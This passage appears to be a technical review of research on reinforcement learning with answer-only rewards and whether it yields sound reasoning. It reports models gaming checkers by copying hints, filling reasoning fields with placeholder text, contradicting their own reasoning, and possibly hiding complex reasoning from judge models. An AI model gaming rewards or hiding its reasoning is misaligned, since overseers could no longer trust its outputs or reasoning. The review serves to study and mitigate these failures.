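The average advantage for flawed reasoning is negative only because its wrong answers outweigh its right ones. Each lucky response gets the same advantage as a sound one, because the formula uses only the reward. Lucky responses get a larger advantage at the 2% rate than at the 42.5% rate, but they make up only about 14 in 1,000 responses, compared with 298 at the higher rate.

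### From the average to the trained model

The effect of those 298 lucky responses depends on whether the model can learn to repeat them. If flawed reasoning still succeeds 42.5% of the time whatever the model learns, it earns less reward on average than sound reasoning and eventually disappears. But if the model can learn to repeat the particular flawed responses that gave the right answer, an idealized update that changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage makes sound and lucky responses more likely at the same rate, while wrong answers disappear. Sound reasoning rises from 30% of responses to about 50%, but the other half are false positives, and the sound share of correct answers never changes.

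The proof also works for any other property of a response, so training favours any habit that accompanies right answers, whether or not it helps to produce them. Wen and colleagues replace "correct and incorrect" reasoning with "long and short" to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. If long responses are right more often, their average advantage is positive.

Another difficulty is that a model can only attempt a sound derivation, and the attempt may fail. Suppose the correct option in a training set is always A, and a model attempts a derivation half the time and otherwise just chooses A. Let 70% of the attempts be sound and right, and the rest flawed and wrong. Sound responses are then always right, while all other responses, including those that just choose A, are right 77% of the time. The theorem's condition therefore holds, and sound responses have an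 average advantage of +0.42. But attempts as a whole are right only 70% of the time, compared with 100% for just choosing A, so attempts have an average advantage of −0.42. An update that acts on the habit of attempting derivations will therefore weaken it.

This is essentially what happened to the smaller models that Mishra and colleagues trained on questions whose correct answer was always A. Wen and colleagues allow for exceptions, acknowledging that a bias from a model's original training can produce right answers by chance, that RLVR may then reinforce it, and that other techniques may be needed to correct it.

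### Counting only sound solutions

To test their explanation of the Pass@K results, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K. Like the verified Pass@N of Mang and colleagues, it counts a response only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 checked each solution several times. Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which require approval from at least one check, a majority of checks, or every check.

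They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an openly released model trained from it with RLVR. By ordinary Pass@K, the original model caught up as K grew. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that exam was released after the original model's training data cutoff. On MATH-500 and AMC23, two other sets of competition problems, the original model already found sound solutions within a few attempts, so training made less difference. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers, the trained model did no better.

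The judge is also a weak point, since its mistakes affect the results more at large K. Because it also had to reject incomplete reasoning, some of the gap may come from the trained model writing out more of its steps. Manual checks of some of the hardest cases supported the judge's verdicts, but the main comparison covers only one pair of models.

Wen and colleagues also repeated DAPO-Qwen-32B's training and tracked the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning. It rose throughout training on both easy and hard questions. Giving sound and lucky responses equal advantages would not by itself raise this share, so sound methods probably carried over between questions better than luck did. But the rise was slow. After 180 steps, nearly all answers to the easy questions were correct, but a substantial share of the responses still had flawed reasoning. On the hard questions, accuracy rose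 faster than the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

#### Luck that does not carry over

Further evidence comes from problems that models fail to learn despite occasional rewards. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) studied mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. It called a problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct response during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end, in each of three runs.

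For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30.2% of the hard problems were unlearnable and 25.6% were learned. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 16.7% and 14.2%. On most of the remaining problems, at least one run produced no correct response. Correct responses to the unlearnable problems often contained incoherent or wrong steps.

A shortage of rewards doesn't explain the failure. Chen and colleagues replayed earlier successes so that every group of eight contained exactly one correct response, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. Loosening the limits on each update didn't help either.

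They then calculated how each problem's correct responses would change the model's parameters. The changes were very similar across easy problems, but those from an unlearnable problem had little in common with those from any other problem. A lucky response can therefore change the model a lot while teaching it almost nothing that helps on other problems. With longer training, the reward on some unlearnable problems suddenly jumped while accuracy on separate test problems fell, as one would expect if the model had begun to memorize answers.

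*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) used a framework based on formal logic to classify errors in the individual steps of mathematical reasoning. RLVR made the steps more coherent, especially on problems that only the trained model solved. But coherent steps can still form an invalid argument, so this finding supports a weaker claim than the one Wen and colleagues make.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

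A response can contain a correct derivation that played no part in producing its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., ICML 2026) measures this with two scores.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures whether the model's answer changes when its reasoning is cut short:

1. Keep only the first $k$ tokens of the reasoning and force the model to answer at once.
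2. Record $p_k$, the probability it then gives to its original answer.
3. Compare $p_k$ with $p_T$, the probability after all $T$ tokens, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), a measure of difference that is zero when the two are equal.
4. Average the result over every place where the reasoning could be cut.

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

A CIR near zero means the model would have given the same answer without its reasoning. CIR is highest when the answer becomes likely only near the end of the reasoning. A derivation that reaches the answer halfway through, with the rest only checking it, therefore scores lower, even if the model needed every step of the first half.

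Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. A program deletes the stated answer from the text, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, works out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. *CRoS* (2026), a later paper on rewarding causal importance, points out that SR measures whether the text contains enough information, not whether the model used it.

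#### Results on forty tasks

Yu and colleagues used 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated problems that range from geometry to small sudokus. For each task they trained a copy of Qwen2.5-3B on 20,000 examples, with a reward that depended only on the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1.

The reasoning sometimes lost nearly all its content. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, a Llama 3.2-3B model ended up writing "reasoning process here" in its reasoning field. This is the prompt's placeholder text, and it would pass a format check.

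Many of these tasks evidently didn't require written reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the 3-billion-parameter model to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average 5.3 points less accurate than these copies. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. In the theorem's terms, an empty or irrelevant chain of thought succeeds about as often as a sound one on the low-scoring tasks, so rewarding correct answers barely favours sound reasoning there.

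Both scores reliably rose only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Tasks with higher CIR or SR before training also tended to have higher values afterwards. Neither score fell on every task. On the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, for example, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

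*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion mathematically. It analyses a very simple model that must follow a path through a network of points, a task it cannot solve without writing intermediate steps. The paper proves that rewarding only the final answer leads this model to learn to follow the path point by point, provided that the training data contain enough short paths. Without enough of them, learning becomes infeasible.

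#### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. They chose eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write clear step-by-step solutions. They trained the model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answer field, then applied RLVR as before. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

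| Worked solutions before RLVR | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Collecting 64 examples takes little effort, but it requires a stronger model or an expert who can already solve the task.

The other remedy, which needs no examples, adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either score generally raised both, while final accuracy stayed about the same. A weight of 1 on the added score gave the best results. At that weight, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning earns as much as a correct answer with insufficient reasoning, so the stable accuracy is somewhat surprising. Yu and colleagues confirmed the accuracy result for CIR with three more runs, but did not do the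 same for SR because of the cost of calling GPT-4o-mini.

A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning, since the reader would then have the question both times. To test for this, Yu and colleagues deleted paraphrases of the question from the reasoning before scoring, and SR still improved. The added rewards also produced more concrete steps and calculations, though with a less varied vocabulary. The rewards did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks the model could barely solve, because they add no information about how to solve those tasks.

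Neither score measures whether the reasoning is valid. The earlier response about Jo's book drops a minus sign to get the right number of hours, but it could score well on both because its answer probably depends on the calculation, and a reader can follow the calculation to the same answer.

### Why the reward cannot separate them

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied a related problem, in which the checker accepts some wrong answers. For each question $x$, let $p_x$ be the probability that the checker accepts the model's response. RLVR maximizes the average of $p_x$ over all questions. Correct responses and wrongly accepted ones both count toward $p_x$, so shifting probability from one to the other leaves the objective unchanged.

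An answer-only reward treats a correct answer the same whether the model reached it by sound reasoning or by luck (a false positive). If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the objective is 0.6 whether sound reasoning accounts for 50 percentage points and luck for 10, or the reverse.

Maximizing this objective can still change the mixture, because all responses share the same parameters. Moya and colleagues derive the exact condition for an idealized version of training with very small, noise-free steps. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more likely, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. That share grows exactly when

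$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The left-hand term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour wrongly accepted responses even more. The other term is never negative and grows with $q$, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. If the left-hand term is sufficiently negative, the share shrinks. If false positives take the place of wrongly accepted answers, the same condition determines whether lucky responses become more common relative to soundly reasoned ones.

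Moya and colleagues also prove that no method can tell correct responses from wrongly accepted ones using only the training record, because the record would be identical whichever accepted responses were wrong. Reading the reasoning can still help, because a reader who knows what a valid derivation looks like has information that the rewards don't contain.

#### A test that goes against the theorem

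Their experiment with a language model closely resembles the worked example above. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying it earned the reward. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrongly accepted ones and 40% rejected ones.

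If the model reproduced that mixture, correct responses would always earn the reward and incorrect ones would earn it 43% of the time. Substituting correct responses for sound ones in the theorem's formula would again give them an average advantage of about +0.82. Yet after 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts and only 2.2% were correct. A positive average advantage evidently doesn't guarantee that a type of response becomes more common. Copying the hint probably prevailed because it works the same way on every prompt, while applying the rules leaves many chances for error.

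Wrongly accepted answers don't always become more common during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a small coding model on short Python tasks. Some copies were rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, which pass some wrong programs. Others were rewarded using about a hundred different tests per task. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 400 training steps. On new tasks, the two groups finished within 0.2 points of each other. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had no single trick to learn.

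Moya and colleagues address this by checking some accepted responses properly and using the results to adjust each update. This makes known errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. When they checked every accepted response, 97.2% of test responses were correct, compared with 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them. Doing the same for reasoning would mean examining the derivations behind a sample of correct answers, which is much harder than checking digits.

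### Vestigial reasoning

Training reinforces everything in a rewarded response, so text that contributes nothing to the answer can survive, just as a lucky derivation can. The online essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* calls such text vestigial. The model may have needed it earlier in training, or the text may only have appeared alongside right answers.

The essay's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which a model approves or rejects loan applications after writing an analysis. The reward follows a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The essay describes how the reasoning could become vestigial:

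1. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance, with an analysis of income or employment that may not mention nationality.
2. The reward reinforces both the approval and the analysis.
3. The model gradually learns to use nationality directly when it gives its answer.
4. From then on, mentioning nationality in the analysis earns nothing extra, and the irrelevant analysis costs nothing.

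Whether training makes the model mention the rule depends on how such mentions correlated with reward at the start. If the rule is to approve applicants with a positive net income, a model that discusses income will usually decide correctly, so training tends to reinforce the discussion. If the rule is to approve those with a negative net income, discussing it usually leads to the wrong decision. The model still learns the rule, but training favours analyses that ignore or downplay income.

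One of the loan study's researchers tested whether the trained model needed its analysis by forcing it to answer immediately. The model followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time with its analysis and 73.6% without it, or 81.3% if the prompt no longer asked for one. The researcher's essay concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That conclusion seems too strong, because if a blind choice between approving and rejecting is right about half the time, the model kept only about 48% to 63% of its advantage over chance. It could apply much of the rule without writing anything, but the experiment doesn't show that the text was useless.

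The essay's author would not be surprised if parts of this account were wrong. A reader replied that a length penalty would probably remove most vestigial text. The author agreed but warned that the penalty could also encourage a model to hide reasoning in fewer words.

#### Changes inside the model

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes in internal activations across 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B saved at different points in its RLVR training. On GSM8K, first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%.

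The researchers planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's activations. In the main test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for all 13 versions of the model, with no clear trend. Another classifier, trained to distinguish early versions from late ones, scored 0.93 using activations at the final answer but near chance using those at the reasoning steps.

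Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes what the model outputs but not how it represents reasoning errors internally. This fits the idea that a model can learn to give better answers without learning to reason better, but it doesn't establish that the written reasoning is vestigial. The classifiers can show that information about an error is present, but not whether the model uses it. The evidence also comes from one small model whose accuracy improved by only 3.3 points, and the earliest version had already been trained for 200 steps.

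### Which findings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement between Wen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues arises because they measured different things. A model's derivations can become valid more often while its answers depend on them less, for instance if it learns to solve easy problems immediately and then writes out a correct explanation. Neither team applied the other's measures to its own models, and the two teams used very different tasks. Both found improvement on difficult competition mathematics, where a model usually needs to write out its work.

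The evidence conflicts on how widely the theorem applies. Wen and colleagues state it for any question that meets their assumptions and conclude that the share of sound reasoning must rise. But a model that has learned to fill its reasoning field with placeholder text no longer reasons soundly in writing, by any measure. Their assumptions may not hold on that task, because flawed or missing reasoning does just as well. The digit experiment is harder to reconcile with the theorem, because the better type of response almost vanished even though it apparently had the higher success rate. The formula for the average advantage is correct, but the conclusion about how training changes the model needs a further assumption about how an update on one response affects the others.

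The different outcomes for wrongly accepted answers are compatible. Copying a hint worked on every prompt, while the faulty programs succeeded for unrelated reasons, and Moya and colleagues' condition allows the share of errors to grow or shrink. The stable activations in OLMo-2-1B are also compatible with the early gains that Wen and colleagues observed, because those gains appeared within the first 20 steps of training a much larger model, and detecting a planted error is a different skill from writing a sound solution.

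Researchers still disagree about what models could do before training. Bangera and Gupta take the 94.5% success rate over 256 attempts as proof that the model already had the knowledge, although even their earliest version had undergone some RLVR. That rate is based only on final answers, a practice that Wen and colleagues criticize. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to check how many of those early successes came from sound solutions.

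## Consistency rewards given by a judge model

Training on answers alone can leave a model arguing for one option and choosing another. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tracked this problem in *CLARITY* using JEC-QA, a set of Chinese judicial examination questions. As accuracy rose during training, the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7% to 31%. Their remedy is a consistency reward, in which a judge model works out which answer the reasoning supports and the response loses points if it gives a different one.

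### Three kinds of contradiction

In one response, the trained model answers a question about a company that agreed to buy equipment it had borrowed. The seller would keep ownership until the company paid, but a fire destroyed the equipment before it had paid. The response discusses all four options, accepting A and D and rejecting B and C, but then gives A and C as the correct options. This matches the reference answer, so the response earns the full reward.

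Lin and colleagues sort such contradictions by what the reasoning says about the options:

| Kind | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Over-exclusion | Rejects every option | Includes an option it rejected |
| Over-selection | Accepts several options | Gives only some of them |
| Dissociated answer | Settles on certain options | Gives a different one |

Over-selection and dissociated answers made up most of the increase. Lin and colleagues infer that the model was becoming less likely to rule out wrong options. Over-selection is arguably the mildest kind, since adding a sentence on why C beats B might complete the argument, while a dissociated answer needs a different argument.

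By the end of training, the model answered 1,236 of 2,114 test questions correctly, but 285 of those correct answers (23%) were false positives because they contradicted the reasoning before them. Contradictions were more common among wrong answers, at 365 of 878 (42%), so the final answer did not always improve on the reasoning it contradicted. Hard questions may produce both wrong answers and muddled reasoning.

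DeepSeek-V3 labelled the contradictions, and its labels correlated only 0.610 with a human rater's. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but labelling errors alone would not easily produce a fourfold increase.

The problem also occurs outside examinations. In *OS-Oracle* (2025), a model learning to assess actions on a computer screen sometimes gave reasons that supported an action and then judged the action to be wrong. But answer-only training doesn't always reduce agreement between reasoning and decision. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports that this agreement was about 2 points higher after answer-only training than in the base model, though about 7 points lower than after training on written rationales.

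### What the judge checks

The judge in *CLARITY* is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It receives the question and the reasoning, but not the final answer, and names the options that the reasoning endorses. A program then compares those options with the answer. In the main stage of training, the reward has three parts:

- 1 if the answer contains all the correct options and no others, and 0 otherwise
- −1 if the answer differs from the options the judge named, or if the judge finds no clear verdict
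- −0.1 if the response has the wrong format

The judge has to interpret sentences such as "Option B is invalid", but it needs no knowledge of law. Lin and colleagues also used the same 7-billion-parameter model to look for any error in the reasoning. That worked no better than rewarding answers alone, probably because the model had too little knowledge of the subjects.

The four responses from the beginning of the report illustrate a limit of the narrow check. The correct option is C, and all four have the right format.

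| Response | Written reasoning | Answer | Answer reward | Consistency penalty | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derives C by valid steps | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.90 |
| 2 | States only that C fits best | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.90 |
| 3 | Argues for B | C | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 4 | Derives C by valid steps | B | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.51 |

The penalty works on Response 3, whose advantage was +0.58 under the outcome reward. But Response 2, the bare guess, still earns as much reward as the full derivation, because "C fits best" clearly identifies C as the answer. Response 2's advantage rises from +0.58 to +0.90.

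A model can also remove a contradiction between its reasoning and its answer by changing the answer to follow the reasoning, or by choosing the answer first and writing an argument to match. Both earn the same consistency score, but the second earns more total reward on average if the answers the model chooses first are more accurate than the ones its reasoning leads to.

### Shallow reasoning and weak judges

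When Lin and colleagues applied the consistency reward from the start of training, the responses became much shorter. More of them treated the question as a whole instead of analysing each option, even for questions that needed detailed analysis. The researchers suggest that the model learned to prefer simple reasoning and perhaps to hide complicated reasoning that might be penalised. A long derivation gives the judge more chances to find a contradiction or lose track of the verdict.

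In the example, the response to the equipment question first gives A and C as the correct answers, then spends one sentence on each option. These explanations happen to support the answer, so the example shows thin reasoning more than false reasoning, but they give a lawyer little to check.

Smaller judges made the reward easier to exploit. Lin and colleagues measured how many of the contradictions labelled by DeepSeek-V3 each judge could detect:

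| Judge | Contradictions detected |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% |

Suppose a model's reasoning supports B, but the model has learned that on similar questions C is correct 70% of the time and B only 20%. If it follows its reasoning and answers B, it earns 0.2 on average. If it contradicts its reasoning and answers C, the 7-billion-parameter judge reduces its average reward to 0.7 − 0.94 = −0.24. With the smallest judge, the average is 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49, so the contradiction still pays. (The calculation ignores false alarms, which Lin and colleagues don't report.)

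Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge produced worse responses. According to Lin and colleagues, it encouraged superficial text that a weak judge could easily interpret. Replacing the judge with fixed text patterns was no better, as accuracy fell by 11.4% and the model wrote short responses designed to match the patterns.

A more capable judge can have drawbacks too. *CORA* (2026), on models that reason about images, compared GPT-4o-mini with a small judge trained only to decide whether the reasoning supports the answer. GPT-4o-mini led to fewer contradictions, but accuracy was 2.92 points lower. The paper suggests that GPT-4o-mini may have relied on its own knowledge of the subject instead of checking only whether the reasoning and answer agreed.

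### Two stages and regrouped questions

To prevent the shallow responses, Lin and colleagues added a short first stage in which the model practised discussing each option. This stage used 500 questions and rewarded format and structure, not correct answers, though one passage in the appendix says it also rewarded correct answers. The second stage dropped the structural requirement and introduced the answer reward and the consistency penalty.

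The structural check is superficial. In the published algorithm, a program searches the reasoning for each option's letter, so "A, B and D are wrong" followed by "C is right" would pass. The check still helped, presumably because the model usually discussed the options it mentioned. In the second stage, responses that treated the question as a whole became more common again and then levelled off. Lin and colleagues interpret this as the model adapting its style to the question, but a partial return of the shortcut would look similar.

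They also made some of the questions harder:

1. Combine a question with each of its options to form separate statements, each true or false.
2. Have DeepSeek-V3 reword the statements and add invented names and places.
3. Group statements from different questions at random, and ask which of them are correct or which are wrong.

After 100 steps of the second stage, these new questions replaced the half of the training set that was easiest for the base model. The options of an ordinary examination question are often related, so recognizing the correct one may be enough to rule out the rest. Regrouping forces the model to assess each statement separately. It also makes blind guessing less likely to succeed, because any combination of the five statements can be correct, which gives 32 possible answers instead of the five in a standard medical question.

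### Fewer contradictions, similar accuracy

Lin and colleagues tested the method on law and medicine. Their main measure, shown in the table, counts answers that are correct and agree with the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is valid.

| Training | Correct and consistent, law | Accuracy, law | Correct and consistent, medicine | Accuracy, medicine | Correct and consistent, average | Accuracy, average |
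|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 45.0% | 58.5% | 57.8% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 61.1% |
| Regrouped questions only | 47.4% | 56.9% | 62.4% | 65.3% | 55.1% | 61.1% |
| Two stages only | 52.3% | 56.3% | 59.7% | 62.3% | 56.0% | 59.3% |
| Both | 54.4% | 56.4% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 58.9% | 61.3% |

With both changes, the share of answers that were correct and also consistent rose by 7.5 points on average. Accuracy alone rose by only 0.2 points on average and fell by 2.1 points in law, although the paper's abstract describes the larger gain as one in final accuracy. Regrouping the questions without any consistency reward produced about half of the 7.5-point gain, which suggests that some contradictions arise because the training questions are too easy to answer by shortcuts.

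The number of correct legal answers that contradicted their reasoning fell from 285 to 42. Contradictions fell by 526 across right and wrong answers together. But responses that were consistent and correct rose by only 199, while those that were consistent and wrong rose by 327. The method thus did much more for coherence than for accuracy. Coherence still has some value, because a reader who finds a flaw in a consistent argument has a reason to doubt the answer.

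A small human evaluation found modest improvements. People who had passed the relevant professional examinations rated 50 responses on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality rated | Law, answer reward only | Law, full method | Medicine, answer reward only | Medicine, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Use of professional knowledge | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
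| Readability | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

In law, the share of responses with contradictions fell from 31% to 6%, but the score for logical correctness rose by only 0.1, which could easily be chance in a sample this small. Either the raters gave little weight to contradictions or the reasoning had other faults that the reward did not affect.

The published examples contain such faults. On the equipment question, the fully trained model reasons that an agreement to retain ownership should be in writing, then rejects option D, which says exactly that. On a medical question, it recommends ceftriaxone with azithromycin but chooses B, which is cefixime with azithromycin. Each response names the same letter in its reasoning and its answer, so it can pass the consistency check even though its explanation doesn't support that letter.

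### Ranking the correct responses

A judge model can assess more than whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) compared several ways of rewarding the whole chain of thought in a model that answers questions about images. In one of its examples, the reasoning arrives at X = −11, but the final answer is 10, which is correct.

The correct-but-inconsistent rate is the share of all responses that have the right answer but reasoning that contradicts it or fails to justify it. Subtracting this rate from accuracy gives the share that is both correct and consistent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct was trained with four rewards and tested on 2,500 questions from five collections.

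| Training reward | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Answer only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| Answer and a score for each step | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| Answer and a separate score for each response | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| Answer and a ranking of correct responses | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Answer-only training raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but an increase in inconsistent responses cancelled nearly all of the gain. The share of answers that were both correct and consistent peaked at about 51% after 20 to 30 steps and fell to 47.4% by step 140, so stopping sooner would have helped.

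The correct-but-inconsistent rate rose on both multiple-choice questions, from 2.4% to 7.0%, and open-ended ones, from 0.2% to 3.1%. The training data also made a large difference. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, the rate fell from 1.9% to 1.2%.

Some of the contradictions are probably labelling errors by the judge, which could not see the images. On some questions the options appeared only in the image and the text gave just their letters, so the judge could wrongly flag a response that described an option and then answered with its letter. The judge also tended to miss late corrections, where a response revised an early conclusion without much explanation.

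#### How the ranking reward works

The most successful reward gives wrong answers 0 and has a judge model, gpt-oss-20b, rank all the correct responses to a question at once. A response gets one point for each response ranked below it and half a point for each tie. Its score is this total divided by the number of other correct responses, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Each correct response receives 1 point plus a ranking reward, which is its score minus the group's average score.

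In the running example, a good judge would rank the full derivation first, the bare guess next and the argument for B last. It would score them 1, 0.5 and 0, which become ranking rewards of +0.5, 0 and −0.5. The total rewards for the four responses are then 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, with advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The guess still has a positive advantage, but it is only a third as large as the derivation's.

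This protection works only when the group contains a better correct response to compare with the guess. If the guess is the only correct response in its group, or if every correct response is an equally poor guess, its ranking reward is 0 and it earns the full point. The reward is therefore least useful on hard questions, where sound solutions are rare and a lone correct guess already receives a large advantage.

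Jia and colleagues argue that ranking does better than separate scoring because comparing responses gives the judge a common standard. When they repeated the scoring four times on the same responses, the variance of the rewards was 38% lower with ranking. Part of that drop may occur because ranking always gives wrong answers a reward of 0, so their rewards can't vary. Only the ranking judge received the reference answer, so the comparison between the two methods doesn't isolate the benefit of ranking.

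A process reward model, which is a network trained to score reasoning steps, gave the reward for individual steps. This reward kept contradictions low but barely improved accuracy. Jia and colleagues think the model in training began to write responses too unlike the ones the process reward model had learned from.

### Coherent text that ignores the question

Scores for reasoning can also depend too much on how coherent the text is. An early study of this bias, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), tested how reward models that estimate whether a mathematical solution is correct respond when parts of the input are missing.

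In one test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a reward model selected the best. The table gives the average accuracy of the selected solutions on four sets of problems. Without selection, accuracy was 64.4%.

| Input to the reward model | 1.5-billion-parameter reward model | 7-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 67.4% |
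| Question deleted | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| First half of the steps deleted | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| Question replaced by another | 65.4% | 64.7% |
| Last half of the steps deleted | 64.6% | 64.5% |

Deleting the later steps removed nearly all the benefit of selection, but deleting the question had little effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and complete, rather than whether it follows from the problem. A fluent solution can therefore score well even if it has little to do with the question.

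The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Solutions usually repeat the important numbers and conditions, so a reward model can often infer the missing question. When the models did have the question, replacing it with another lowered accuracy, so their scores depended partly on whether the solution matched the question. Selection also improved this strong model by only two or three points in total, so any harm would be hard to detect.

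A weaker model provides a more sensitive test. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using the reward model to select from eight solutions per problem raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%. Deleting the question reduced accuracy to 32.2%, so about 70% of the gain remained. With the wrong question, accuracy was 24.0%, slightly worse than with no selection.

These were small, openly released reward models working only on mathematics, and newer judges may do better. But with some rewards, the judge lacks information it would need. In the experiments by Jia and colleagues, the judge that scored responses one at a time did not see the image and was told not to penalize claims that could plausibly come from it. A response that misread a diagram, argued coherently from the mistake and reached the right answer could therefore earn a high score.

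A judge that checks only whether the reasoning agrees with the answer has an even narrower task. It can do that task perfectly and still approve reasoning that never uses the facts of the case, as long as the reasoning names the same option as the answer.

### Consistency across steps

In programming tasks, running the code can replace the judge model. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what a program returns for a given input. The model divides the program into blocks. For each block, it copies the code, explains what happens and lists the value of every variable afterwards. Running the program shows whether those values are right.

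Let $\delta_t$ be 1 if the code and values for block $t$ are correct and 0 otherwise, and let $w_t$ be a weight that is larger for blocks with more branches and loops. For a response in the required format, the process reward is:

$$R_{\text{process}} = 2\,\frac{\sum_{t} w_t \prod_{j=1}^{t}\delta_j}{\sum_{t} w_t}$$

The product becomes 0 at the first mistake and stays there, so later blocks earn nothing. A correct final answer earns 2 more points, but only if every block is correct.

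One of the study's examples has four blocks with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the program returns 15. A fully correct response earns 4 points. A response that gets a value wrong in the third block but still reaches 15 by luck earns 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. An outcome reward would give the two responses the same score. The judge in *CLARITY* would too, as long as the flawed reasoning ended at 15.

Qin and colleagues measured progress by the share of blocks that a model completed correctly before its first mistake. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, this share rose from 14.62% to 55.08%. Average accuracy on three tests reached 82.57%, compared with 79.20% for the best rival method, which rewarded only final answers.

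The paper's figures cast doubt on its claim that the reward can completely solve reward hacking. A response with no mistakes scores 100% on the block measure, so an average of 55% means at most 55% of responses had no mistakes. Since about 83% of the answers were correct, at least 27% of responses apparently had a correct answer but an incorrect block. Some of these blocks may contain only minor recording errors, because the variables have to match exactly.

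Cancelling credit after the first mistake contributed little to accuracy. In versions without the paper's sampling method, removing that rule lowered average accuracy from 81.48% to 81.26%, while removing the whole process reward lowered it to 80.56%. The rule may improve the reasoning more than the answers, but Qin and colleagues don't report the block measure without it. The reward also ignores the content of each block's written explanation, as long as the explanation isn't empty.

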